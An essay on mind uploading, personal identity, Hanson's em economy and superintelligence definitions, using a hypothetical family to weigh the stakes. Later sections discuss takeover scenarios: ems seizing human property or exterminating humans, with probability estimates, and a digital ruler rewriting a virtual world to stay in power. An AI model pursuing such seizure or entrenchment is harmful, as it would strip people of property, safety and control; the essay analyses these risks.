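Jaeger also objects that every swap takes time. Athenians could repair a ship in dry dock, but a surgeon cannot switch off a living brain, change the parts and start it again. He therefore thinks the mind might end at some particular swap. But people lose individual neurons in everyday life without any apparent break in consciousness.

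Jaeger challenges his opponents to carry out the experiment. It would be most informative if it went wrong, because a patient who became confused or lost memories would show that the replacements lacked something. If the patient seemed well, functionalists would claim success, but a sceptic could still maintain that the patient was no longer conscious. Chalmers expects that most people would side with the functionalists once their own friends and relatives had artificial neurons and behaved normally. He may be right, but those people could still be mistaken.

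### Why a faithful copy might lack consciousness

*Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) gives a short version of the best-known argument that computers cannot think, which comes from the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a huge rule book in English. People pass in pieces of paper covered with squiggles, and the book tells him which squiggles to write in reply. The squiggles are Chinese, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle thinks a computer is in the same position, since it too only follows rules for handling symbols.

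Functionalists often reply that the man in Searle's Chinese room is only one part of the system, and that a brain understands English even though no single neuron does. Searle answers that the room as a whole understands no more than the man does. The comparison with uploading is also loose, because a rule book for answering questions need not resemble anything in a Chinese speaker's head, while an emulation would reproduce the workings of a particular brain.

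A follower of Searle can still object that a simulation is never the real thing, just as a computer model of a volcano doesn't erupt. Chalmers replies that this depends on what is being simulated. A simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer is purely a matter of organisation, and he thinks gradual replacement shows that the same is true of consciousness. He also points out that nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness, so not seeing how silicon could do it is no special reason to rule silicon out.

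The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more specific reason to doubt that an upload would be conscious. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a unified whole, which depends on the hardware, not the program. An ordinary processor passes data through fairly simple circuits, so its physical structure would not resemble a brain's even while it ran a perfect emulation. The emulation could talk about its childhood with great feeling and have almost no conscious experience. Hardware made of artificial neurons connected like real ones might be much more conscious.

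Functionalists reply with another version of Chalmers's patient, in which the tiny machines send each neuron's work by radio to an ordinary computer. Integrated information theory implies that the patient's experience would shrink or disappear during the transfer, although nothing they said or did would change. Functionalists find that incredible, while supporters of the theory accept it. Someone worried about losing experience this way could insist on brain-like (neuromorphic) hardware.

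Jaeger reaches a broader conclusion than Tononi's. He thinks today's computers cannot have selves or feelings because, unlike organisms, they do not continually make and maintain themselves. He allows that creatures with a very different chemistry, even one not based on carbon, might have minds. But he explains how organisms differ from computers much more fully than he explains why this difference should produce experience. His view could be right, but the essay does not establish it.

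### Four ways to be copied

Even if uploads are conscious, the parent in our invented family could still die in the process. Chalmers asks his readers to imagine a twin who matches him molecule for molecule, with the same organisation and the same kind of experiences. If somebody killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not save him, so copying a person's organisation cannot guarantee that the same person continues.

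Philosophers disagree about what else survival requires. On the bodily view, a person lasts only as long as their brain or living body does. On the psychological view, continuity of memory, plans and character is enough. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that once we know all the facts about bodily and psychological continuity, there is no further fact about whether the person has survived. He thought that psychological continuity is what people have reason to care about, even when the later person is not the same person as the earlier one.

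| What happens to the parent | Bodily view | Psychological view | No further fact (Parfit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scan destroys the brain and one copy runs | The parent dies | The parent survives as the copy | What matters continues in the copy |
| A scan leaves the brain unharmed and one copy runs | The parent is the original | Both have a claim, and many versions favour the original | What matters continues in both |
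| Machines replace the brain bit by bit | The parent probably dies, at no clear moment | The parent survives | What matters continues, and there may be no exact answer about identity |
| A scan destroys the brain and two copies run | The parent dies | Both have an equal claim, but they cannot both be the parent | The parent is neither copy, but what matters continues in both |

The best support for the bodily view is the case of a harmless scan. The parent goes home afterwards, while a copy wakes up in a computer and remembers the same fifty years of diary-keeping. Most people would say that the parent still owns the house and that the copy is somebody new, even if it believes otherwise. But it is hard to see why destroying the brain should turn the copy into the parent. Some philosophers answer that a person continues as whoever is most closely connected to them, which is the original if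 the original survives and otherwise the copy. A drawback, Chalmers notes, is that whether the copy is the parent then depends on what happens to somebody else.

Gradual replacement suggests that a person could survive uploading. Chalmers imagines that surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's brain every month for 100 months. If the man after each operation is the same person as the man before it, then the man at the end is the same person as the man at the start. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which operation killed him, or else that he died gradually. And if replacing a tiny part can kill someone, the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might be killing us too.

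Chalmers then imagines the replacement happening faster. If someone can survive a replacement that takes years, they can presumably survive one that takes hours, minutes or seconds. An instant replacement, which amounts to destructive uploading, is hard to distinguish from a very fast one. A critic can reply that the stages in between matter. Replacing a ship's planks one at a time seems to leave the same ship, whereas building a replica from scratch seems to produce a different one.

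A second copy creates a problem for the psychological view. Suppose a clinic destroys the parent's brain and starts a copy in London. On this view, the parent has survived. A technician in Tokyo then starts another copy from the same scan. The two copies will soon be thinking different thoughts, so they cannot both be the parent, and neither has the better claim. If that means the parent has died, then the technician ended a life in London without touching anything there. Parfit answers that the parent's connection to each copy is just as good as it would have been to a single one, so the existence of a second copy cannot make the outcome a failure.

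His answer is harder to accept when the original person is dying. Suppose the parent has a harmless scan and then falls fatally ill, while the copy stays healthy. On Parfit's view, this is about as good for the parent as ordinary survival. Many people would feel that the parent still faced death, and that the copy was a comfort only in the way that a child is. In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang (2026) turns this feeling into a dilemma: if the upload is not conscious, its continuing is meaningless, and if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". But the second half of the dilemma assumes that psychological continuity is not enough, which Parfit and others dispute.

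Chalmers leans towards thinking that people could survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before trying it. He is fairly confident that they could survive gradual replacement, but that method is the furthest from being possible, since nobody has a machine that can take over from a living neuron in the way he describes.

He also considers rebuilding people from records such as videos, letters and medical scans, which a superintelligent AI might be able to do. For the parent, this would raise the same questions about identity, and the earlier problem that a diary contains little information about its author's brain.

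### A friend who has gone digital

*Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, by Karnofsky, describes how these puzzles might arise for someone who had never read philosophy. In the first sketch, your friend Alice emails to suggest a video call. She can't meet in person because she is now a digital person, Karnofsky's term for someone who exists as software in a virtual environment. A clinic put her under anaesthetic, removed her brain, sliced it up and scanned it. She woke on a beautiful mountainside, a few inches taller and without her chronic back pain. When you tell her she seems to be dead, she disagrees. She says death frightens her because there would be nobody like her in the world, her plans would come to nothing and the people who love her would lose her, and that none of this has happened.

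Alice would say all this whether or not the original Alice had survived, because the emulation has her memories and her way of talking. Her cheerfulness is therefore not evidence of survival. Each item on her list could also be true if the original Alice had died and a conscious replica had taken over her life, so a person who fears that their own experience will stop would want to know more.

Over the following years in Karnofsky's sketch, your friends start to follow Alice, some because they are dying, some for a job that requires them to think as fast as their digital colleagues, and some because their families have already gone. Parents of young children hesitate longest. The employee in our family might face the choice at 60, with a grown-up child who has already uploaded and no good job offers left for people who haven't. Under that kind of pressure, many people would probably upload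 without having settled whether they would survive. In the FAQ, Karnofsky responds to the question of whether a digital copy of him would be him with "Sort of, but it doesn't really matter much." He means that the answer matters little to how digital people would change the world, though it would matter a great deal to the employee.

In the second sketch, you are already a digital person with a report due, and you order a temporary copy of yourself to write half of it. You go to sleep and wake up in a hotel room. On a video call, the original you explains that you are the copy. If you write your half, you can have dinner with your favourite people and then go to sleep. Tomorrow the original will carry on with your life, without any memory of your day. You object that this sounds like dying. The original compares it to an ordinary night, when you lose consciousness and somebody with your body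 and memories gets up in the morning. After more argument, you get two other choices. You can retire to a community of copies that runs much more slowly, or stay at normal speed as a kind of identical twin and never make a temporary copy again.

The comparison with sleep is weaker than it sounds. Someone who wakes up in the morning usually remembers the evening before, and their plans follow from it. Tomorrow's version of you would have no such connection with the copy's last day, because it would descend from the other you, who spent that day somewhere else. Deleting the copy might be like losing one day's memories, or it might be the death of a person who had existed for a day. McKenzie and colleagues report that supporters of emulation disagree about this. Some think that each branch immediately becomes a separate person, while others think that deleting one can be acceptable if the memories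 survive elsewhere. Whether anyone would accept such work depends partly on economics, but the sketch shows how easily a person could agree to make a copy without considering that they might wake up as it.

### Agar's wager against uploading

Agar thinks that people can decide against uploading without settling any of these arguments. He models his case on Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven makes it rational to try to believe in God. Agar contrasts Kurzweil, who expects people to upload and become vastly more intelligent, with Searle. Agar assumes that uploading destroys the brain.

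| | If Kurzweil is right | If Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | You live, and miss the greatest enhancements | You live, and escape death |
| You upload | You live longer, free of disease and far more intelligent | You are dead, and an unconscious machine replaces you |

Agar argues that nobody should treat the chance that Searle is right as zero, because so many intelligent people disagree about consciousness. Somebody who is 80 per cent sure that computers can think might readily defend that view in a seminar, but Agar thinks the remaining 20 per cent chance that they can't, or even a smaller chance, would make uploading irrational.

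Whether it is enough depends on what the person stands to gain. Let S be the value of the life someone would have if they refused, U the value of a successful life as an upload, and p the chance of success. If death counts as zero, uploading has the higher expected value only when

pU > S

With p at 0.8, life as an upload has to be worth more than 1.25 times the life the person already has. If we simply count years, an employee with 45 years left would need more than about 56 years as an upload. That isn't a high bar, since an upload cannot get cancer. Agar therefore needs people to have much more to lose by uploading, and he argues that they would. He suggests that by the time anyone can upload, medicine may have given biological people very long and healthy lives, perhaps of a thousand years, and they could enjoy many enhancements while keeping their brains.

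The table's left-hand column also leaves out the risk that a conscious upload would not be the same person. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that uploads are conscious, but only 50 per cent sure that a conscious upload would be them, has a 40 per cent chance of success by their own estimates. To justify uploading, life as an upload would then have to be worth more than 2.5 times as much as the life they gave up.

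In *Searle's wager* (2011), the philosopher Neil Levy objects to the principle behind the wager. He argues that a rule against doing anything that might cause death cannot guide anyone, because too many actions might, including driving to the clinic. This is a good reply to Agar's claim that any uncertainty makes uploading irrational. It is less convincing against a 20 per cent chance of death, which few people would accept in order to drive somewhere.

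Somebody who is already dying has less to lose by uploading. Agar concedes that a person about to die of cancer would be choosing between certain death and a merely possible one, though he doubts that many candidates for uploading would be in that position. If the parent has six months to live and puts the chance of success at only 20 per cent, uploading is worth it by the same count of years as long as a successful upload would last more than two and a half years. If a clinic scans a brain only after legal death, the patient has no remaining life to lose.

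McKenzie and colleagues raise the possibility that an emulation might run on a system controlled by somebody who does not have its interests at heart. For a person who believes that the emulation would be them, this is a reason to fear that uploading would work. Neither Agar's table nor the calculation above includes the possibility of a life worse than death.

### What people believe about uploading

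Surveys of professional philosophers show no consensus about survival. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 34 per cent of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one out of new matter, though not about uploading. Those with a psychological view chose survival over death by 67 per cent to 22, and those with a biological view chose death by 70 per cent to 12.

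The 2020 edition asked about teletransportation again and added a question about mind uploading, which it described as replacing the brain with a digital emulation. Between April and June 2025, McKenzie and colleagues asked their biostasis practitioners what they thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", and told them to imagine that it was done optimally.

| Group and question | Survival or revival | Death or no revival |
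|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2009, teletransporter | 38% | 31% |
| Philosophers, 2020, teletransporter | 35% | 40% |
| Philosophers, 2020, uploading | About 27% | About 54% |
| Biostasis practitioners, 2025, emulation | 73% | 23% |

Philosophers were more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation, perhaps because an upload raises a doubt about consciousness that a new biological body does not. The practitioners' optimism is unsurprising, since they have chosen to work on revival. Only 22 of the 46 practitioners invited took part, so 23 per cent means five people. Four of those five mostly or fully expected that emulation would not be revival, a notable minority in a group with good reason to be hopeful.

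Specialists are more confident about consciousness alone. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI experts, philosophers and forecasters. It defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and respondents gave a median probability of 90 per cent that such minds are possible in principle. The median was 88 per cent for brain simulations and 70 per cent for machine learning systems such as language models. But respondents gave brain simulations a median chance of only 15 per cent of being the first digital minds, since they expected other kinds of AI to develop much faster.

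Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. They also cite the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 36 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, more than any other view. Karnofsky instead cites a PhilPapers figure of 56.5 per cent of philosophers who accept physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and expects the vast majority of them to agree that a detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. But a physicalist can think that consciousness depends on a physical feature of brains that computers lack, so the figure for functionalism is a better guide to how many philosophers would agree.

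People may judge uploading on grounds other than whether the person would survive. Michael Laakasuo, a psychologist in Helsinki, and his colleagues asked people for their moral reactions to a story about a scientist who uploads his mind. Those who knew a lot of science fiction tended to approve of the upload. Those who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared more about purity, tended to condemn it. A family discussing whether a parent should upload might therefore disagree strongly before anyone mentioned consciousness or personal identity.

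## What a society of copied minds would do to biological humans

Somebody who refuses to upload may still have to earn a living among people who agreed to it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes such a society in *The Age of Em* (2016). "Em" is his word for a brain emulation that lives and works in an economy of emulations. He assumes that ems are cheap to make and copy, that they can run at different speeds, and that they arrive before any other kind of AI matches human ability. His economic argument doesn't require a copy to be the same person as the original, since an employer only needs it to do the same work.

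### Why copying would push wages down

Skilled workers can charge far more than they need to survive, partly because it takes decades to raise and train another. An employer who had trained one em could copy it as soon as there was a computer to run the copy. The price of the computer would then be the main limit on the number of workers.

Hanson had already traced the effect on wages in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), using an emulated contract lawyer as his example. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start from scratch while she kept her job, spouse and possessions. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to find its life worth living. If the copy can't afford a computer to run on, an investor lends it the money and takes repayments from its wages. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their pay a little. Copying stops only when pay has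 fallen to about the lowest amount that any capable emulated lawyer will accept, and by then a large share of all contract lawyers may be copies of that lawyer.

Suppose that a human lawyer earns $150,000 a year and that the hardware and power for an em doing the same work cost $2,000 a year (both figures are invented). The first copy earns 75 times what it costs to run, so investors will pay for more. Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs. In this example, the wage would be at most about $8,000 a year. An em could live on that, but the human lawyer, who needs food and housing, couldn't. The wage would fall further as computers got cheaper.

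Most people would probably refuse to live on such terms. But a few willing ems can still drive wages down by copying themselves until they fill the profession, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up.

Ordinary machines have not had this effect on wages because their strengths are so different from people's. As Hanson explains in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), this difference lets machines and people each keep the jobs they do better. An em has almost the same strengths as a person, so if it is much better value in one job, it is probably better value in nearly all of them. The need for a body might delay the change a little in physical jobs, and in 1994 Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

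All of this depends on what the law allows. Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Governments could limit copying, but he thinks that a worldwide limit would require strong surveillance and that a ban in one country would only move the business to another.

### Life at a thousand times human speed

The table converts Hanson's main figures, which come from the book and the interview, into ordinary time and numbers.

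| Feature of the em economy | Hanson's figure | In ordinary human terms |
|---|---|---|
| Typical speed of an em | 1,000 times human | An em lives through about 11 months while a person sleeps for eight hours |
| Useful career | About a century of the em's own time | About 37 days |
| Life of a typical copy | A few hours of its own time | About 11 seconds, if it lasts three hours |
| People with very many copies | A few hundred to 1,000 | At most about one person in eight million |
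| Time for output to double | About a month | About 4,100 times as much output after a year |
| Length of the em era | A year or two | 1,000 to 2,000 years of em history |

Some of these figures vary. Hanson told Klein that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans, but in the book most wages go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one person. He also gives the doubling time as "a few weeks" in places, but uses one month for most of the book's calculations.

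A typical em would do the 40-year-old employee's remaining 27 years of work in ten days. The employee is very unlikely to become one of the much-copied originals, whom Hanson compares to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The eight-year-old's chances would be slightly better, because Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers and later ones of young people, who learn more easily. Hanson told Klein that parents might consider teaching their children to be ready to emigrate to the new civilization.

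Most workers in this economy would be "spurs", Hanson's word for temporary copies like the one asked to write half a report in Karnofsky's sketch. A spur would end or retire within a working day. Ems who last longer would work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day.

Ems would also live very close together. To hold a natural conversation in virtual reality, two ems running at the typical speed must be within about 15 kilometres of each other. Light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that distance and back, which feels to them like a tenth of a second. Hanson therefore expects a few hot, extremely dense cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume. This would leave the rest of the Earth to biological humans, at least for a while.

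For the family, the difference in speed might matter more than the distance. A ten-minute phone call with the employee would take about a week of a typical em's life. Ems could slow down to talk, and retired ems would run slowly anyway, but an em in the middle of a career would have to give up a lot of working time to stay close to a human friend.

### What would happen to $100,000

Hanson expects humans to earn no wages but, as a group, to get richer very quickly, because they would start out owning the land, companies and patents from which the em economy grew. If output doubled every month and an employee's investments kept pace, $100,000 would become about $410 million in a year.

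The result depends heavily on how much money a person has at the start. Suppose two neighbours have lost their jobs. Their savings double every month, and each spends $4,000 at the end of the month. The one who starts with $4,100 will have more than $400,000 after a year, while the one who starts with $3,900 will run out in the sixth month. Someone with no capital has nothing to invest and, on Hanson's assumptions, can't find paid work either.

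Much also depends on how closely returns follow growth. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, who criticised the book in a series of Econlib posts, wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Doubling it would mean growth of roughly 6 per cent a year.

| What happens to the employee's investments | $100,000 after one year |
|---|---|
| They double every month, like output | About $410 million |
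| They double every two months | $6.4 million |
| They grow by 6 per cent a year | $106,000 |
| Somebody takes them | Nothing |

Hanson's case for monthly doubling rests partly on how fast machines could copy themselves. In a passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson describes 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long to make, a printer could copy itself in a week. If it took ten times longer, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Hanson's second, weaker clue is that growth sped up greatly with farming and again with industry.

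Caplan replies that planning rules, scarce materials and any task that ems do badly would delay everything. Hanson answers that farming and industry also overcame obstacles. In his second Econlib post (2016), Caplan responds that monthly doubling would require people to overcome an accelerating series of them. The printer example does little to settle this, because it suggests that a factory could copy itself quickly once it had its materials, but not that mines and power stations could expand at the same rate.

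Even if the economy grew that fast, the employee might not end up with $410 million. Hanson expects humans to grow richer but hold a smaller share of total wealth, so their investments would grow somewhat more slowly than output. He also expects wages, which ems would earn, to make up a larger share of the world's income. In 1994 he argued that most people who did not upload would still gain, but only if they owned shares in firms that lent money to ems, and if a large enough part of the ems' wages went to repay those loans. A house in a quiet suburb or a fixed-rate bond would not give the employee the same stake.

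The money might also buy less than it seems to. Hanson wrote in a comment on Caplan's post that an em economy would mostly produce what ems need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling. The supply of sunny houses by the sea would not grow 4,100-fold, and the employee would bid for them against other newly rich humans.

The employee might also be unable to get at the money in time. Much of it is in a pension fund, and many funds pay out nothing before people reach their late fifties or sixties. Hanson's em era might begin and end before the employee turned 45. Hanson told Klein that the change could take as little as five years once it began, and that people should get assets or insurance beforehand to cover their needs. But an ordinary insurer relies on most of its customers not claiming in the same year. A collapse in wages would affect all of them at once, so only an insurer with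 large investments in the em economy could pay.

To help people without capital, Hanson would rather tax ems than ban them, and give the money to those who lose out. He admits that politicians often fail at this kind of bargain. He also points out that if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich. Some human jobs might also survive, since rich humans might pay for a human nurse or teacher. That could help the 75-year-old parent find care and the employee find work, though it probably wouldn't help everyone who needed care or work.

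Caplan complains that Hanson devotes only about 2 per cent of the book to biological humans. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that very little happens to them during the em era. Caplan finds this bizarre, because by Hanson's own account they become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. He asks how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of status, religion and politics. Hanson says only that they would no longer be the centre of attention, and that ems would feel gratitude towards them but not respect. The employee would have to find something else to do at about 42, and could not count on the em majority to take an interest in it.

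### Whether ems would be obedient

Hanson's ems fall in love, follow religions and quarrel over politics. Caplan doubts that anybody would copy such people when they could copy humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve their employers without complaint. In that case, he says, most of the book's detail would be wrong. To test this, he checked five random pages in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* and concluded that Hanson was about 80 per cent wrong.

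In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson makes his own count of the same pages and finds that Caplan disagreed with 12 of the 19 claims Caplan had properly assessed, or 63 per cent. Hanson attributes half of those disagreements solely to Caplan picturing ems as literally robot-like, and says the most productive people he knows are nothing like that. He accepts that ems might be more submissive than today's workers, but points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked about 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably human.

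Caplan also expects ems to be slaves. He argues that most people would not regard them as human, so the law wouldn't either, and their makers would decide who was copied and the conditions each copy woke up in. Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either expect to be treated as human or be killed against their will. But a volunteer could expect good treatment and be wrong. In 1994 Hanson himself warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an em, millions of copies might be tortured into working in secret.

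Caplan and Hanson disagree partly about whether terror makes people work well. Caplan cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and built a bomb quickly. He thinks threats would work even better on ems, because a slave owner who cannot tell what each worker can do will set some quotas too high and punish people pointlessly, while the owner of a thousand copies of one worker would know exactly what to demand. Hanson answers that pain seems useful mainly in routine physical work, and that slaves in Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany were not known for their productivity. Caplan objects that most research on motivation concerns workers who are free to quit.

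The history does not settle the dispute, and *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) calls some statements in Hanson's summary of that history simply wrong. Hanson's best argument here is that an owner would save very little by enslaving ems if free ems already worked for little more than the cost of their hardware.

Docile ems would be safer for humans. In a summary on Econlib, Caplan says that biological humans would then remain in charge of business and politics, and he thinks they would own everything. But he is talking about humans as a group, and an employee with no shares in the firms that own ems would still lose their salary.

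### Whether human property would be safe

Caplan thinks that if ems turned out to be more like ordinary people, they would probably take humans' property and might kill them. He supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, but ems live so fast that he puts the chance at about 40 per cent for each human year.

That figure requires about 100 em generations in a year. At Hanson's typical speed, ems experience 1,000 years in a calendar year, or 40 generations of 25 years, which puts the risk at about 18 per cent. Over a two-year em era it would be about 33 per cent. These totals assume that each generation's risk is independent of what earlier generations did. If the first ems set up institutions that later ones kept, the risk could be much lower. Caplan instead expects it to rise as ems lose touch with humans and come to see themselves as a separate people.

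Hanson's main answer is that societies today don't kill their retired people and take their savings. Doing so would threaten the laws and markets everyone else depends on, and most workers have retired relatives and friends. Ems who expected to retire would have a similar reason to protect the property of people who no longer work. In 1994 he made the same point by asking why short people don't rise up and kill everyone tall. They have tall friends, and they would wonder which group might be next. He noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and concluded that humans should let ems live and work among them.

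By that standard, the society in *The Age of Em* looks dangerous. Its humans live far from the em cities, do no work that ems need, and cannot easily hold a conversation with a typical em. Retired ems would probably be their best allies, since they also run slowly and live on what they own.

Hanson calls the comparison with retirees only "a reasonable hope", and says he knows little about what would follow the em era. After debating Hanson in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30 per cent. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30 per cent. Even a 10 per cent chance would be far higher than a 40-year-old's ordinary risk of dying within a year, so the employee would need to consider that risk alongside the $410 million.

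In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) reach a conclusion close to Caplan's without assuming that ems would be hostile. If wars, revolutions and seizures of property kept happening as often as they have in history, but at digital speed, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. They conclude that human security would depend on extremely stable peace and legal protection. This requires much more than ems and humans sharing the same courts and banks, as Hanson hopes they will.

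### Karnofsky's digital people

In his 2021 essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky writes much less about markets than Hanson does. He agrees that copying could make the economy double every year or even every month. But he explores different possibilities because he mostly assumes that digital people are conscious and have human rights, whereas Hanson's main scenario is compatible with many legal systems.

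One effect would be a better understanding of how to live. Researchers who want to know whether meditation helps people must now either compare people who differ in many other ways or run a large and expensive trial. A digital person could make a copy that meditated for several years at high speed, and then compare the copy with themselves. Others could test careers, cities or schools in the same way. Copies of one person could also each hear the same argument from a speaker who appeared to be of a different race or sex, and find out whether prejudice affected their judgement. Karnofsky adds that without proper consent such experiments could lead to enormous abuse.

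Digital people could also live in virtual worlds without hunger, cancer or violence. Most of these gains would go to people who uploaded. The parent in our family would still have an ageing body, and would benefit only if digital researchers improved medicine for biological people. The child might gain more from the experiments, because emulations of human minds should respond to schools and careers much as humans do. But results from people who never got ill or had to earn a living might not apply to a biological teenager.

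The same control could make a bad government permanent. Karnofsky imagines a community of digital people whose government turns authoritarian and abolishes their rights. Its leader then rewrites the virtual world so that nobody inside can remove the leader from power. If the leader seems about to lose power, the program prevents it or resets everything to an earlier state. Neither the leader nor the citizens age, so the regime need never face a succession. Only someone outside could stop it, by hacking or destroying the computers, which might be light years away after a long expansion into space.

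A biological employee would live outside such a world, and nobody could reset their memory. But their savings, electricity and food might all depend on an economy run by that government. Karnofsky points out that this kind of control could also be used to protect basic rights and prevent dictatorship. The extreme stability that Bostrom and Shulman want for humans' property would carry the same danger, because institutions strong enough to protect a good settlement for centuries could also protect a bad one.

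### Votes and benefits when people can copy themselves

Giving ems full legal equality might prevent a slave society, but it could also ruin biological humans, as Shulman and Bostrom show in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). Suppose a country of 10 million people pays each of them a basic income of $12,000 a year, at a total cost of $120 billion. If a billion ems move in with an equal right to the money, each payment falls to about $119, which might be enough for an em to live on but not a human. A billion ems is not many by the standards of Hanson, who once estimated that billions of tiny ems could live and work in a single high-rise building.

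Humans would then be about 1 per cent of the voters, so they couldn't vote to restore the old payment or stop the majority from taking their property. Hanson thinks giving each em one vote would work badly, and suggests weighting votes by speed. If humans voted in the same elections under that system, a typical em's vote would count a thousand times as much as the employee's, and humans would have about 0.001 per cent of the total vote.

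Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who makes copies might have to share one vote with them. They argue that this rule need not be prejudice against machines, because humans would surely adopt similar rules if they could copy themselves at will. In Hanson's society, the rule would protect humans very well. If nearly all ems descended from 1,000 people, they would share about 1,000 votes. But nearly everybody in the society would then have almost no say, and a billion ems might not tolerate that for long.

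Governments could regulate copying. Anyone who makes a copy might have to deposit enough money to support it, or apply for a permit under a quota. Bostrom and Shulman think officials would also have to monitor privately owned computers, since somebody could create, imprison or torture a person inside one. They suggest a digital inspector who searches the machine, reports any crime and forgets everything else. Protecting the employee's pension might therefore require letting an inspector search the family's computers.

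Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise over resources, in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. If output doubled every month for two years, the human share would still be about 1,700 times everything the world produces now. The hard part would be ensuring that the digital majority kept to the bargain after humans had lost the power to enforce it.

One solution they consider is to create a large majority of digital minds who want to keep it. They recognise that this might be wrong, since many people would object to parents engineering a child's preferences before birth. They reply that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, and may as well choose ones with good results. This argument works better for a mind designed from scratch than for an em, who would already have the preferences of the person scanned.

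## Superintelligence and the argument that machines would reach it

A superintelligence would have far greater abilities than an em, which starts with those of one particular human. The best-known argument that machines will reach that level is that a machine good enough at designing machines could build a better successor, which could build a better one still. Whether this process would speed up or slow down depends partly on quantities that researchers have begun to estimate.

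### How far above human ability

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people in nearly everything, including scientific discovery, good judgement and dealing with others. It could be made of anything and need not be conscious. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

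A chess program that beats every grandmaster is too narrow to count as superintelligent, since it can't write a letter or plan a holiday. Human-level AI is broad enough, but may not be far enough ahead of people. A machine 2 per cent better than the best person at everything would meet the survey standard that Sarma and colleagues report, which is to outperform people at every task, but it wouldn't be superintelligent.

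Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence. One is a speed superintelligence, which can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). At a thousand times human speed, a translator who normally needs six months for a novel would finish it in under five hours.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Bostrom's condition, as given on the EA Forum, is that together they must vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general areas. One example might be ten million artificial engineers who could redesign a country's power grid, hospitals and railways at once. Such a system does best on jobs that can be divided into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that ten people looking for one fact online will find it only slightly faster than one person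 would.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words of the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual comparison is between people and other animals. A million chimpanzees would never work out what a mortgage is, however long they had, and a quality superintelligence might have ideas equally far beyond any number of humans. The three forms of superintelligence are good at different things, but any of them could eventually build the others.

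A fast emulation of a tax clerk fits the first form but may not fit the general definition. Vinge doubted that speed alone was enough, and Chalmers likewise doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence.

### Why a company does not qualify

Bostrom argued in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, even though large organisations can do things that no individual can, such as building airliners. They aren't intellects, he wrote, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A physicist could answer on its behalf, but the answers would be only as clever as that physicist.

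*Superintelligence 5* uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target shop. An employee can respond at once, but with only one person's intelligence. The company may have been much smarter than any individual when it planned its staffing and security, but that planning could have taken months or years.

Bostrom's later definition of collective superintelligence automatically excludes today's organisations, because they are among the current systems that a collective superintelligence must outperform. His answer therefore depends partly on where he chose to set the standard. Someone could call the world's scientists a superintelligence without making a factual mistake, but they would need another word for the machines that Good and Chalmers have in mind.

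### Good's argument and Chalmers's three premises

Good thought that once a machine could design better machines than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided the reasoning into premises, so that critics would have to say which one they reject:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
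2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

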